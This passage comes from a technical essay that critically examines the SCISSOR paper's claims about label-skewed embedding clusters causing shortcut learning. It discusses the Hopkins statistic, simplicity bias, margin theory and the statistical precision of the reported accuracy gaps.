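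Chew and colleagues measured this with a second RoBERTa, trained on reviews without the filter. They gave it a word's 100 nearest neighbours from before and after fine-tuning, and averaged the change in the predicted probability of one label. For "movie", the change was 67.4 percentage points after fine-tuning on filtered reviews and 0.09 after fine-tuning on unfiltered ones. In a similar test on online comments, where they linked "people" to toxicity, the change was 28.72 points with the filter and 2.79 without it.

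After fine-tuning, words can be neighbours because they predict the same label, even if their meanings differ. The training labels may have produced a cluster with skewed labels in a fine-tuned model, so the cluster isn't evidence that the pretrained model's clusters skewed the fine-tuned model's predictions. To test that, researchers need to find the clusters before fine-tuning.

The result for "film" fits the claim badly. "Film" was among the closest neighbours of "movie" at the start, so if the model had learned to treat that region as negative, the score for "film" should have changed too. It was 0.03 with or without the filter. This is probably because the filter applied only to reviews that contained "movie", so the training data still had positive reviews of films to correct the model. In the ice cream example, by contrast, the training data contain no reviews of ice cream. Chew and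 colleagues also fed the words to the model one at a time, and the model may respond differently to whole reviews.

### Less is known about images

The evidence for vision models is weaker. The clustering test by Saleknia and Sabokrou suggests that DINOv2 groups pictures partly by subject, but the test is crude because it uses few clusters.

*SCISSOR* adds results for DINOv2 and two other image models, ViT and Swin, on chest X-rays (Chest-XRay) and pictures of letters (Not-MNIST). It isn't obvious what a topic would be in either dataset. X-rays might cluster by patient size or machine, and letters by typeface, but Yang and colleagues compared clusters with topics and words only for text. For images, they report only one statistic, which measures how strongly the embeddings cluster.

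### The Hopkins statistic

That statistic goes back to Hopkins and Skellam, who introduced it in 1954 to study where plants grow. It compares the data with points scattered at random. First pick m of the real points and measure the distance w from each to its nearest neighbour in the data. Then place m new points at random in the same space and measure the distance u from each to the nearest real point. In clustered data, real points have close neighbours, while random points often land in empty areas, so u tends to be larger than w. Wright gives the formula as:

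H = Σ uᵢᵈ / (Σ uᵢᵈ + Σ wᵢᵈ)

The exponent d should equal the number of dimensions. Values near 0.5 indicate random scatter, and values near 1 indicate clusters.

Wright illustrates H with a map of 62 redwood seedlings. Three seedlings had neighbours at distances of 0.028, 0.028 and 0.12, and three random points had neighbours at 0.085, 0.078 and 0.158. Each distance is squared because the map has two dimensions, which gives an H of about 0.71. Yang and colleagues use the reverse convention, in which low values mean clusters, so the seedlings would score 0.29 on their scale.

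Yang and colleagues tested three models on each of four datasets and got far lower values, with 11 of the 12 below 10⁻⁶. BERT, for example, scores 1.74 × 10⁻⁸ on Yelp reviews and 1.59 × 10⁻⁸ on GYAFC, a collection of formal and informal sentences. They take this as evidence that natural data inherently form strong clusters in the embedding space.

They don't give their formula, but the values make sense only with a large exponent. With an exponent of 1, a value of 10⁻⁸ would mean that real points had neighbours about a hundred million times closer than random points did. With an exponent equal to the number of dimensions, a tiny difference is enough. BERT's embeddings have 768 dimensions. Suppose that the distances from real points are all 2.3% shorter than those from random points. On the scale in *SCISSOR*, the result would be:

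| Dimensions | Statistic (low means clustered) |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.49 |
| 10 | 0.44 |
| 100 | 0.09 |
| 768 | 0.000000017 |

The same small difference looks like random scatter on a map but like overwhelming evidence of clusters in BERT's embedding space. The last value is nearly the same as the one Yang and colleagues report for BERT on Yelp.

The low values show that the embeddings aren't spread evenly through the whole space. If they were, real and random points would have equally close neighbours on average in any number of dimensions, so high dimension alone would not produce the low values. But embeddings can be spread unevenly without forming separate groups, and in 768 dimensions even slight unevenness of this kind is enough to push the statistic close to zero.

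Wright scattered 250 points evenly over a square and got a median H of 0.51, as expected. When he kept only the points inside a circle but still drew the random points from the square, the median rose to 0.75 because some random points fell in the empty corners. *Feature Space Topology Control via Hopkins Loss* (2025) gives 0.75 as the level above which H indicates clustering with 90% confidence, yet the points in the circle had no clusters. Correlated variables also leave corners empty. In Wright's example, a set of black cherry trees, hardly any tall trees have thin trunks. The numbers in an embedding are probably correlated too, and a space with 768 dimensions has an enormous number of corners.

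*Mixed Data Clustering Survey and Challenges* (2025) points out that a single dense clump can also produce a high H, even though there would be nothing to divide into clusters. Wright advises researchers to ask, before using the statistic, whether random scatter was ever possible and whether the data have many more than two dimensions. His examples have at most 12 dimensions, and much of the early work on the statistic used only two or a few. The statistical literature therefore gives good reasons to distrust values near 10⁻⁸, but it offers no direct test on data like BERT's embeddings.

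The comparisons between datasets are even less reliable. *SCISSOR* states that Not-MNIST is markedly more random than Chest-XRay and that this may explain why its method helped less on Not-MNIST. But in its reported values, Chest-XRay is more random for all three models.

| | ViT | Swin | DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest-XRay | 8.87 × 10⁻⁷ | 7.83 × 10⁻⁹ | 5.06 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Not-MNIST | 4.07 × 10⁻⁷ | 4.93 × 10⁻⁹ | 3.01 × 10⁻⁸ |

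Low values indicate clustering, so Not-MNIST is the more clustered dataset by this measure. Neither reading deserves much weight, because in 768 dimensions the twofold gap for ViT corresponds to a difference of about 0.1% in the distances. Yang and colleagues also write that the statistic rises with model size, but LLaMA, the largest language model they tested, has the lowest value, 0.

### What do the SCISSOR clusters contain?

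Yang and colleagues checked whether their text clusters correspond to topics. They trained an LDA topic model on each dataset and computed the adjusted Rand index between its topics and the clusters.

| Model | Yelp | GYAFC |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 1.93 | 0.62 |
| RoBERTa | 2.44 | 0.13 |
| LLaMA | 0.15 | 0.00 |

They describe this as a clear positive correlation between clusters and topics. But the index can't exceed 1, so 1.93 and 2.44 can't be ordinary values. They are most likely percentages, because the paper says it multiplies its word-overlap figures by 100. If so, the highest value is 0.0244 and the lowest is 0, compared with 0.28 for the ten reviews above, so the clusters match topics hardly better than chance.

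The clusters may still be related to topics. LDA may have found poor topics, especially since many of the texts are single sentences. In Aharoni and Goldberg's experiment, LDA could barely tell legislation from subtitles, while BERT separated them easily. The clusters might also be much smaller than the topics. If Markov clustering divided the food reviews into hundreds of small groups, each could be purely about food and the index would still be low. Measuring purity or reading some of the clusters would have helped to distinguish these cases.

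Yang and colleagues also measured the word overlap between two texts with the Jaccard coefficient, the number of words that occur in both texts divided by the number that occur in either. "The soup was cold" and "The beer was cold" share three of five words, so their coefficient is 0.6. They used 100,000 random samplings to compute the average coefficient for pairs in the same cluster and for pairs in different clusters. The table gives both averages as percentages.

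| | Same cluster | Different clusters |
|---|---|---|
| GYAFC, BERT | 3.06 | 1.87 |
| GYAFC, RoBERTa | 2.53 | 2.26 |
| GYAFC, LLaMA | 2.34 | 2.27 |
| Yelp, BERT | 11.35 | 6.80 |
| Yelp, RoBERTa | 11.56 | 6.50 |
| Yelp, LLaMA | 7.12 | 6.99 |

All six differences are statistically significant, but with so many samples even a trivial difference would be. The differences are tiny for LLaMA but substantial for BERT, where texts in the same cluster share about two-thirds more vocabulary than texts in different clusters. On a second measure, based on how many edits turn one text into the other, texts in the same cluster were somewhat more alike for BERT and RoBERTa, and there was no significant difference for LLaMA.

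This is better evidence than the Hopkins values that the BERT and RoBERTa clusters reflect something real in the texts. It gives less support to the idea that the clusters are purely semantic, since shared words are the kind of surface feature that *SCISSOR* contrasts with meaning. The coefficient also doesn't show which words the texts share. They could be "pizza" and "waiter", which would fit the food example, or "the" and "was", which would suggest similar sentence structure.

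The words that texts in a cluster share could also be "great" and "delicious". In that case the cluster would be mostly positive because its texts express the same opinion. Opinion is the core feature in sentiment classification, so a classifier that relied on such a cluster would be doing roughly what its developers intended. Yang and colleagues select clusters by label skew, and a cluster formed around an opinion would be among the most skewed. The same problem arises with GYAFC, where the label is a sentence's formality and formal sentences may well have similar embeddings. To rule this out, someone would have to check that the positive and negative texts in a skewed cluster share a subject and differ in opinion.

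## Why would a classifier follow the majority label of a cluster?

Suppose the clusters follow the topic, as in the example of the 200 reviews. A classifier might then follow the cluster because it is the best evidence available. It might also follow the cluster when the opinion alone would be enough to predict the label, and the reasons for that are less obvious.

### When the cluster is the best evidence

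Log-odds let us compare two pieces of evidence. In the example, 90 of the 100 positive reviews are about food, compared with 10 of the 100 negative ones. Food reviews are nine times as common among positive reviews, so being about food adds ln 9 ≈ 2.20 to the log-odds that a review is positive. Being about furniture subtracts the same amount.

Suppose the classifier has also learned a sentiment cue, such as a count of approving and disapproving words, which is right for 85% of reviews. The cue adds or subtracts ln(0.85/0.15) = 1.73. If the cue is equally reliable for both labels and in both clusters, it is independent of the cluster given the label, so its contribution can be added to the cluster's.

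| Cluster | Cue | Log-odds of positive | Probability of positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food | Positive | 2.20 + 1.73 = 3.93 | 98% |
| Food | Negative | 2.20 − 1.73 = 0.46 | 61% |
| Furniture | Positive | −2.20 + 1.73 = −0.46 | 39% |
| Furniture | Negative | −2.20 − 1.73 = −3.93 | 2% |

When the cluster and the cue disagree, the best rule that combines them always follows the cluster. It therefore gives the same labels as the cluster alone, and its accuracy is again 90% on similar reviews and 50% on balanced clusters. Following only the cue would score 85% on both. ERM minimizes error only on the training data, so it favors following the cluster, which is 5 points more accurate on similar reviews but 35 points less accurate on balanced clusters.

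A cue that is right 95% of the time contributes log-odds of ln 19 = 2.94, which is more than the cluster's 2.20, so the classifier follows the cue whenever the two conflict. It then scores 95% on both kinds of test. The cluster still affects its confidence. The classifier gives a food review with a negative cue a 32% chance of being positive, and a furniture review with the same cue a 0.6% chance. In real reviews some opinions are clearer than others, and the cluster would still decide the label of any review whose wording contributes less than 2.20.

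The opinion cue may also be more reliable in one cluster than in another. Suppose it is right for 95% of food reviews and 75% of furniture reviews. When the cue and the majority label disagree, the best rule follows the cue for food and the majority label for furniture. This rule scores 92.5% on data like the training set and 72.5% on clusters with equal numbers of each label. A classifier can therefore use the opinion for one topic and the shortcut for another.

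*Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves a more general version of this trade-off for regression models, showing that relying on a spurious correlation can improve performance on data like the training data. In such cases, the classifier has found the best rule for the data it was given, so the shortcut isn't a failure of training.

This explanation only works while the classifier identifies opinions imperfectly. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, point out that in many tasks the core feature completely determines the label. For example, hair colour determines whether a photograph shows someone with blond hair. A classifier could reach zero loss using the core feature alone, yet ordinary training still produces shortcuts.

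### Simple features first

One proposed reason is simplicity bias, the tendency of neural networks to learn simple rules before complex ones. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) measures the simplicity of a feature by the number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to separate the labels as well as possible using only that feature. If all positive examples have values above zero and all negative ones have values below, the boundary needs one piece. If the labels alternate across five bands of values, it needs four.

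The experiments used datasets in which one simple feature needed one cut to separate the labels, the complex features needed four, and every feature predicted the label perfectly. The networks used only the simple feature, even when there were 249 complex ones. Shuffling all the complex features across the test examples made no difference, while shuffling the simple one reduced accuracy to chance. When the simple feature was removed, the networks reached 100% accuracy, which shows that they could learn the complex features.

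In a version with images, Shah and colleagues placed a handwritten 0 above each photograph of a car and a handwritten 1 above each photograph of a truck. Four standard image networks relied only on the digit, although one of them, GoogLeNet, could distinguish cars from trucks with 95.4% accuracy when it had only the photographs.

The bias toward simple features lowered accuracy even on data like the training data. When the simple feature was right only 95% of the time and the complex ones were always right, small networks scored about 95% on the test set. Their accuracy fell to 50% when Shah and colleagues shuffled the simple feature. The log-odds argument can't explain this, because the best rule for those data would have used the complex features.

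These features were designed to be easy to separate, and it isn't clear what would count as one feature in a natural photograph or a review. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) note in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* that earlier demonstrations used partly artificial datasets because the field had no general, rigorous definition of a feature.

The result is also hard to apply to clusters when the pretrained model is frozen and the head is linear, because every rule the head can learn is then a single straight cut. If the head can predict both the topic and the opinion from the embedding, the two are equally simple by this definition, and something other than simplicity must explain why the classifier relies on the topic.

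### How far a feature moves the embedding

A classifier may follow the majority label of a cluster because the feature shared by the cluster is strong, meaning that the embedding moves far when the feature changes. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) makes a related distinction between predictivity, which is how well a feature indicates the label, and availability, which is how easily a network can extract it. In its experiments, which vary the two separately, a network can rely on a more available feature over a more predictive one.

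A simplified model shows why. Each review has a position on a topic axis and an opinion axis. Food reviews are at +a on the topic axis and furniture reviews at −a, while positive reviews are at +b on the opinion axis and negative ones at −b. Since 90% of positive reviews are about food and 10% are about furniture, the average positive review is at 0.9a − 0.1a = 0.8a on the topic axis and +b on the opinion axis. The skew is reversed for negative reviews, so their average is at −0.8a and −b.

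A linear head that starts with all its weights at zero first moves along the line between those two averages, so its weights are proportional to 0.8a and b. A negative food review sits at (a, −b), and its score is therefore proportional to:

0.8a² − b²

If the topics are three times as far apart as the opinions, with a = 3 and b = 1, this comes to 7.2 − 1 = 6.2. The head labels the review positive, even though only the opinion is perfect evidence in this model. Because the distances are squared, a moderately stronger feature has a large advantage early in training.

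Further training can correct this, but how far depends on how much the reviews vary around these positions. The table shows the accuracy of the best linear fit under squared error, with b = 1 throughout and random variation of standard deviation σ on both axes.

| a | σ | Positive food reviews | Negative food reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 91% | 64% |
| 3 | 1 | 99% | 27% |
| 3 | 0.1 | 100% | 100% |

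The opinion is equally hard to read in the first two rows. Only the distance between the topics changes, and that is enough to make the head misclassify most negative food reviews. In the last row, there is so little variation that the opinion is always clear, and the topic has almost no effect on the fully trained head's predictions.

Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, prove related results for linear networks trained on clustered data. They use the neural tangent kernel, which describes how a training step on one example changes the network's output on another. The kernel has a set of directions, each with an eigenvalue λ, and under squared error the remaining error in each direction shrinks as:

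error(t) = error(0) · e^(−ηλt)

Here η is the learning rate and t is the training time, so the network learns directions with large eigenvalues faster. Lim and colleagues find that clusters containing more examples produce larger eigenvalues. If a large cluster and a small one have different labels but nearly the same centre, the direction that separates them has a small eigenvalue. This roughly describes the ten negative food reviews, which are close to 90 positive ones, so a network would be slow to tell the two groups apart.

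Large clusters can also keep more influence after training ends. Lim and colleagues attribute this to variation within clusters. When they made the clusters very tight in a small experiment, changing their sizes no longer moved the decision boundary, much as in the last row of the table.

The researchers also tested a pretrained image network, ResNet-18, on Waterbirds and on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. Labels that followed the shortcut matched the directions with large eigenvalues better than the correct labels did. This is weaker evidence than the proofs, because they chose the shortcut labels based on the network's predictions, so a good match was to be expected.

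*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* argues that the bias is inevitable in a small nonlinear network but not in a linear one. Lim et al. and Puli et al. both derive shortcuts in linear models, under different assumptions about the data. Nonlinearity may make the problem worse, but the data can cause it even in a linear model.

### Memorising the exceptions

Puli and colleagues attribute this behavior to the usual loss function, cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the correct label. This loss never reaches zero, so even when the classifier labels every training example correctly, it can lower its loss by increasing its weights and becoming more confident.

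If a linear classifier can fit all the training data, this process is known to bring it toward the direction of the max-margin solution. An example's margin is the size of its score, counted as positive if the example is on the correct side and negative if it isn't. The max-margin solution has the smallest weights that give every training example a margin of at least 1.

To see how this affects shortcuts, Puli and colleagues generated 1,000 training examples with 300 coordinates each. One coordinate, the core feature, was +1 or −1 and always agreed with the label. Another, the shortcut, was +10 or −10 and agreed with the label in about 90% of examples. The other 298 were random noise. A linear classifier had 100% accuracy on the training data but below 40% on test data where the shortcut agreed with the label only 10% of the time.

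A case with 1,000 examples and a single exception shows why a preference for small weights favours the shortcut. A classifier that uses only the core feature needs a weight of 1 to give every example a margin of 1. A weight of 0.15 on the shortcut gives 999 examples a margin of 1.5 and the exception a margin of −1.5. Tiny weights on the noise coordinates, chosen to match the exception's own noise, can raise its margin by 2.5, to 1, while typically changing the others by only about 0.14. The shortcut and noise weights together have a length of about 0.21, compared with 1 when the classifier uses only the core feature.

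The max-margin solution has the smallest weight vector of any solution, so its weight on the core feature is at most about 0.21. The classifier relies mainly on the shortcut and memorises the exception. In the reviews example, it would learn to label food reviews positive and memorise a few complaints by their product names or typing errors, which wouldn't help it classify a new complaint.

Puli and colleagues prove that a classifier relies on a shortcut when exceptions to it are rare enough, the noise has enough dimensions and the shortcut is strong enough. The model in their example has fewer parameters than training points, so the effect doesn't require an unusually large model.

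Larger models have more room to memorise, but they can make more errors on minority groups even as their average error falls. *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020) found this on two image datasets with overparameterised models, which have far more parameters than they need to fit their training data perfectly. The paper attributes the extra errors to a bias towards solutions that require memorising fewer examples.

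The 200 reviews illustrate this preference. A classifier that follows the cluster has to memorise 20 exceptions, while one that follows the 85%-accurate cue has to memorise 30, so following the cluster takes less memorisation. The 95%-accurate cue leaves only 10 exceptions, which reverses the preference. These counts are only a rough guide, because some examples take larger weights to memorise than others.

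Sagawa and colleagues found that discarding majority-group examples reduced errors on minority groups, while giving minority examples more weight did not. The number of exceptions to each rule may explain the difference. If the developer keeps 10 reviews from each combination of topic and label, the cluster rule has 20 exceptions among 40 reviews, while the 85% cue has about 6. Weighting the reviews leaves the number of exceptions unchanged, and a large model can still memorise them all.

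Researchers still disagree about how much of the problem is due to margins. Puli and colleagues prove that, in their example problem, a classifier with the same margin on every training example would use only the core feature. But Lim and colleagues show that penalising large margins can still leave a shortcut in place. With a strong enough penalty, a linear classifier trained with cross-entropy ends up weighting its features in the same proportions as one trained with squared error. A classifier trained with squared error also favours large clusters when the examples vary.

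The two results are compatible because they assume different data. The core feature in the example by Puli and colleagues has no noise, as if every opinion were perfectly clear. Lim and colleagues allow every feature to vary within a cluster. Real embeddings are probably closer to the second case, so changing the loss function may help without removing the shortcut.

### The argument in SCISSOR

Yang and colleagues offer a different argument in *SCISSOR*, based on how close the embeddings are. It consists of two lemmas. Lemma 3.1 concerns any classifier f whose output changes smoothly with the embedding. If two embeddings x and x′ are less than α apart, the outputs can differ by at most:

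√u · α · ‖∇f(x)‖ + ½Mα

Here u is the number of dimensions, ‖∇f(x)‖ is the steepness of f at x, and M limits how quickly that steepness can change. In the proof, the change in output is a straight-line estimate plus a remainder for the curvature of f. So two reviews with similar embeddings get similar outputs, unless the classifier is steep or sharply curved.

The idea is sound, but the last term of the formula should be ½Mα², because the remainder depends on the square of the distance. When α is below 1, the printed term is larger than necessary, so the statement is still true, but it can fail at larger distances. For f(x) = x²/2, the steepness at 0 is 0 and M is 1. Between 0 and 2 the output rises by 2, while the printed formula allows a rise of only about 1. Without rescaling, embeddings can easily be more than 1 apart.

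The factor √u is also unnecessary, because the linear part can't exceed α‖∇f(x)‖ in any number of dimensions. For BERT, with 768 dimensions, the factor makes that part of the bound about 28 times too loose.

Lemma 3.2 applies this to a small ball of embeddings in which one label is much more common. Yang and colleagues claim that a classifier that minimises training loss will tend to predict the majority label for most points in the ball. They also claim that the expected probability of misclassifying a minority example has a positive lower bound, and that this bound rises during training.

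The first claim is true but shows very little. In the food cluster, even a perfect classifier would predict "positive" for most reviews.

To reach the second claim, Yang and colleagues compare a majority example d and a minority example d̂ with the centre of the ball. Each can differ from the centre by only the amount in Lemma 3.1, so they can differ from each other by twice that amount. With P for the probability that the classifier gives to the majority label, and with the two corrections, the result is:

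P(d̂) > P(d) − 2α‖∇f‖ − Mα²

Suppose the classifier gives a positive food review a probability of 0.95 of being positive, with α = 0.1 and M = 1. If the steepness at the centre is 1, a negative review in the same ball gets a probability of at least 0.95 − 0.20 − 0.01 = 0.74, so the classifier gets it wrong. If the steepness is 5, the lower bound falls to −0.06, which is uninformative because a probability can't be negative.

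The lemma does not prevent the classifier from being steep enough to separate positive from negative reviews within the ball. Suppose the pretrained model represents opinion as well as topic, so that the two groups sit on opposite sides of the ball, 0.1 apart. A logistic classifier, the standard linear classifier that outputs probabilities, could go from 0.95 to 0.05 over that distance with a steepness of about 15. It would classify both groups correctly and have a lower training loss than a classifier that called everything positive. The lemma leaves out core features such as opinion.

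The inequality doesn't depend on the counts of the two labels either. It would still hold if the ball contained equal numbers of each. If the labels were exchanged, it would limit how well the classifier could do on the majority. The imbalance matters only in a separate step of the proof, where Yang and colleagues argue that when majority examples greatly outnumber minority ones, they contribute far more to the gradient, which determines how training changes the parameters, so the classifier fits the majority first.

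The majority's examples plausibly outweigh the minority's early in training, but they needn't keep doing so. With cross-entropy loss, an example's pull on the output is the gap between its predicted probability and its label. Suppose 90 of 100 food reviews are positive, and the classifier has become 99% confident that each of the 100 is positive. The 90 positive reviews then exert a total pull of 90 × 0.01 = 0.9, while the 10 negative ones exert 10 × 0.99 = 9.9, which is eleven times as much.

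The third claim has a similar problem. As training continues, P(d) rises, and the lower bound rises with it if the steepness stays the same. But the weights usually grow during training, as in the account by Puli and colleagues, and larger weights make the classifier steeper. If P(d) went from 0.80 to 0.99 while the steepness went from 1 to 5, the bound would fall from 0.59 to −0.02. The claim needs the assumption that the steepness doesn't grow, which the lemma doesn't include.

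Yang and colleagues also infer that larger models make fewer of these errors, because the lower bound falls when M or u increases. But a lower bound is only a minimum, so a model could still make 30 errors after the bound falls from 20 to 5. The bound also stops depending on u once the unnecessary factor √u is removed. Sagawa and colleagues' results suggest the opposite effect in some settings, so the effect of model size has to be measured.

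Part of the argument holds despite these objections. As α approaches zero, the embeddings become nearly identical, and any classifier of limited steepness must treat them alike. If a frozen pretrained model gives a complaint about soup and a compliment about soup the same embedding, no head can separate them, though fine-tuning could move them apart. The lemmas therefore describe a real risk for opinions that the pretrained model barely represents, but they don't prove that a skewed cluster must cause errors.

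Their explanation of Lemma 3.1 is somewhat confusing. They write that very different outputs for semantically similar inputs suggest bias. But the complaint and the compliment about soup are similar in topic, and a good sentiment classifier should give them very different outputs.

### When more skew helped

Training does not always make the errors worse. Chou and Hoang (2026), in *When Data Imbalance Helps*, found a case in which a more skewed training set helped. They trained small transformers, the type of network that BERT uses, to say whether the sum of five whole numbers, each from 0 to 19, was odd or even. The shortcut was to check only whether the largest number was odd or even.

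They varied the share of training examples in which the shortcut gave the right answer. At 0.50, the shortcut was no better than guessing, and at 0.90 it was right nine times in ten. The shortcut was wrong on all 2,048 lists in the test set. A run counted as successful if the model got every test list right in at least one check during training. The table gives the percentage of the 30 runs that succeeded at each setting. An attention head is a component that controls how much each number in the list contributes to the next step.

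| Model | Share 0.50 | Share 0.70 | Share 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One layer, one head | 33% | 7% | 0% |
| One layer, two heads | 10% | 10% | 3% |
| Two layers, one head | 10% | 27% | 53% |
| Two layers, two heads | 0% | 43% | 77% |

When the shortcut was strong, the single-layer models learned it almost at once and nearly all of them kept it for the whole 15,000 passes through the data, as *SCISSOR* would predict. The two-layer models also learned the shortcut first, and their accuracy on the test lists fell towards zero. Many then recovered, some after a few hundred passes and others after more than 10,000, while still getting the other lists right.

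Chou and Hoang propose that the shortcut helps a model learn the correct rule by becoming saturated. Once the shortcut gives confident, correct answers for 90% of the examples, they have almost no loss left and stop influencing training. The remaining 10% still have large errors, so they dominate each update, as the ten complaints did in the calculation above. A model with a second layer has the capacity to learn the correct rule from these errors. A single-layer model has to use the same parameters for both rules, and those parameters continue to encode the shortcut.

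Some of the measurements fit this account. In the two-layer, two-head models, the successful runs ended with 22% of their attention on the largest number, compared with 62% in the unsuccessful ones. At the end of training, the gradient from the exceptions was 16.8 times as large as the gradient from the other examples.

That ratio is less informative than it looks. It compares averages per example, and there are nine times as many of the other examples, so two opposing gradients cancel when the ratio is about 9. The single-layer models with one head ended at 8.8, with the two gradients pointing in almost exactly opposite directions, so these models had probably stopped changing. The two-layer models exceeded 9, but most of them had already found the correct rule by the end of training, so the ratio can't show what led them to it. Chou and Hoang describe their analysis as correlational.

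The failures at 0.50 need a different explanation, because a shortcut that is no better than guessing can't keep a model from learning the real rule. The task may have been too hard to learn from balanced data in the time allowed. When Chou and Hoang used only the numbers from 0 to 10, all ten two-layer models with two heads succeeded at 0.50. Learning the shortcut may also have given the models part of the solution, since both rules require telling odd numbers from even ones. By contrast, learning to recognize that a review is about food doesn't give a model part of a method for identifying the reviewer's opinion.

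A second layer did not always help either. In a harder task based on remainders after division by three, single-layer models with one head succeeded in 50% of runs at one setting, while no two-layer model exceeded 27%. With stronger weight decay, a penalty on large weights, 21 of 30 two-layer runs succeeded at 0.90, but 15 of them later went back to the shortcut.

These results are a counterexample to the claim that training on skewed data must make minority errors worse. But the models were tiny and trained from scratch on arithmetic, so the results don't show that skewed clusters are good for a pretrained sentiment classifier. The recovery also depended on exceptions, which made up about 1,600 of the 16,384 training examples at a majority share of 0.90. The ice cream example has no such exceptions, so nothing in the training data would correct the classifier.

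## Does training on clusters dominated by one label lower accuracy elsewhere?

Yang and colleagues trained some classifiers on clusters dominated by one label and others on clusters with balanced labels, then tested each classifier on both kinds. This comparison is the main experimental evidence for the cluster claim.

### The comparison

They used two text datasets and two image datasets.

| Dataset | Contents | Task |
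|---|---|---|
| GYAFC | 110,000 pairs of sentences, one formal and one informal | Formal or informal |
| Yelp | Reviews of businesses | Positive or negative |
| Chest-XRay | 5,863 chest X-rays | Healthy or pneumonia |
| Not-MNIST | 19,000 images of letters | Which letter |

The text models were BERT, RoBERTa and LLaMA 3.2, and the image models were ViT, Swin and DINOv2. All six were released between 2018 and 2024.

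After Markov clustering, Yang and colleagues put the examples from skewed clusters in one pool and those from balanced clusters in another. They randomly discarded examples to even out the pools' sizes and label totals, and used 500 random examples from each pool as its test set.

Suppose a shop sells food, furniture, books and toys. Its food reviews are mostly positive and its furniture reviews mostly negative, while reviews of books and toys are evenly split. One classifier trains on the food and furniture reviews, and another on the book and toy reviews. Both then label new reviews from all four categories. For each classifier, Yang and colleagues count reviews from the two categories it trained on as ID data and reviews from the other two as OOD data.

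The researchers don't say how skewed a cluster had to be to qualify, or how many examples remained after they discarded some. Both details matter because discarding examples can remove the skew it is meant to preserve. Suppose two clusters of X-rays each contain 90 sick patients and 10 healthy ones. Balancing the labels overall would mean discarding 160 of the 180 sick patients, which would leave about 10 sick and 10 healthy patients in each cluster, so neither would still be skewed. The method works as intended only if some clusters contain mostly one label and others mostly the other, as food and furniture do.

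### Drops of up to 20 points

After training on skewed clusters, BERT scored about 20 points lower on the balanced clusters of GYAFC than on the skewed ones. ViT and DINOv2 dropped by about the same amount on Chest-XRay. Swin lost only 2 points on Not-MNIST, and LLaMA did almost equally well on both tests.

With balanced training clusters, BERT's gap shrank to about 3 points, and Yang and colleagues found no consistent gap across the models and datasets. Both of their predictions therefore held, at least for some of the smaller models.

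Researchers reported exact accuracies for classifiers trained on skewed clusters and tested on balanced ones, and used these results as the starting point for their later experiments.

| Text model | GYAFC | Yelp |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 70.40% | 81.17% |
| RoBERTa | 73.66% | 75.76% |
| LLaMA | 89.40% | 95.00% |

| Image model | Chest-XRay | Not-MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| ViT | 72.38% | 88.87% |
| Swin | 84.54% | 92.72% |
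| DINOv2 | 68.94% | 85.40% |

If these figures come from the same set-up as the gaps, BERT must have scored about 90% on the skewed clusters of GYAFC.

The LLaMA result is hard to interpret. Yang and colleagues seem to have clustered each model's embeddings separately, so LLaMA's skewed clusters contain different sentences from BERT's. LLaMA's clusters were also almost unrelated to topics or shared words. If the clusters are nearly arbitrary, the skewed and balanced pools are almost random samples of the same data, and a classifier would do equally well on both even if it was prone to shortcuts.

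### How precise are the gaps?

A test on 500 examples has some random error. If a classifier's true accuracy is p, the standard error of its score on n examples is:

√( p(1 − p)/n )

With p = 0.8 and n = 500, the standard error is 1.8 percentage points. A gap is the difference between two such scores, so its standard error is larger, about 2.5 points when both accuracies are near 80%.

The 20-point drops are about eight times their standard error, so the choice of test examples can't explain them. But Swin's 2-point drop on Not-MNIST is only about 1.3 standard errors and could easily be chance. BERT's 3-point gap after balanced training is also uncertain. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about −2 to 8 points, so the true gap could be zero or fairly large.

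These calculations include only the error from choosing test examples. Training the same model again with a different random starting point or order of examples can also change its accuracy. Yang and colleagues report no repeated runs or error bars for the comparison. *RAZOR* (2024), an earlier paper by the same three researchers, gives a spread with each score. There, BERT trained on SNLI scored 91.65 ± 0.80% on SNLI and 70.15 ± 2.89% on MNLI, so its scores varied more on the dataset it wasn't trained on. Variation of that size would also be too small to explain a 20-point drop, but it could hide or create a 3-point one.

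A single test on 500 examples can only give accuracies that are multiples of 0.2%, such as 70.40%. Eight of the twelve accuracies, including 81.17% and 73.66%, are not multiples of 0.2%, so they must come from larger test sets or from averages that the paper doesn't describe.

### Did accuracy fall, or only fail to rise?

The skewed and balanced pools come from the same dataset, with reviews from one website and labels produced by one process, so comparing them tests subpopulation shift in a loose sense. *RAZOR* used a larger shift, training models on SNLI or MNLI and testing each on the other dataset, which was built separately. Yang and colleagues say they adopted *RAZOR*'s method because no standard test set yet existed for shortcuts of this kind. However, they swapped two parts of one dataset, so their results don't show how the classifiers would do on reviews from another website.

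In another respect, the shift is larger than an ordinary subpopulation shift. Every cluster goes entirely into one pool, so a classifier trained on reviews of food and furniture has never seen a book review. The rule "food means positive" doesn't apply to book reviews, so the shortcut can't help the classifier on these new clusters. It also doesn't bias the classifier towards the wrong label, as it would for a complaint about soup.

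The gap could therefore arise because the shortcut raises accuracy on the skewed clusters, or because training on them leaves the classifier worse at recognising opinions, which would lower its accuracy on everything else. Only the second explanation would support the claim that skewed clusters harm accuracy elsewhere. Comparing both classifiers on the same balanced clusters would test this. If the one trained on books and toys scores 80% there and the one trained on food and furniture scores 70%, skewed training is 10 points worse. If both score 70%, skewed training did not lower accuracy there, even if its classifier scored 90% on food and furniture. Yang and colleagues plot all four accuracies for each model but base their conclusions on the gaps.

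Low worst-group accuracy within the skewed clusters would be a more direct sign of a shortcut. If the majority label makes up 90% of each cluster, a classifier with 90% accuracy could be wrong on all 50 or so minority examples in the test set, or on only 10% of them. Only the first result would suggest that it had learned to predict each cluster's majority label.

### Skewed clusters may be easier

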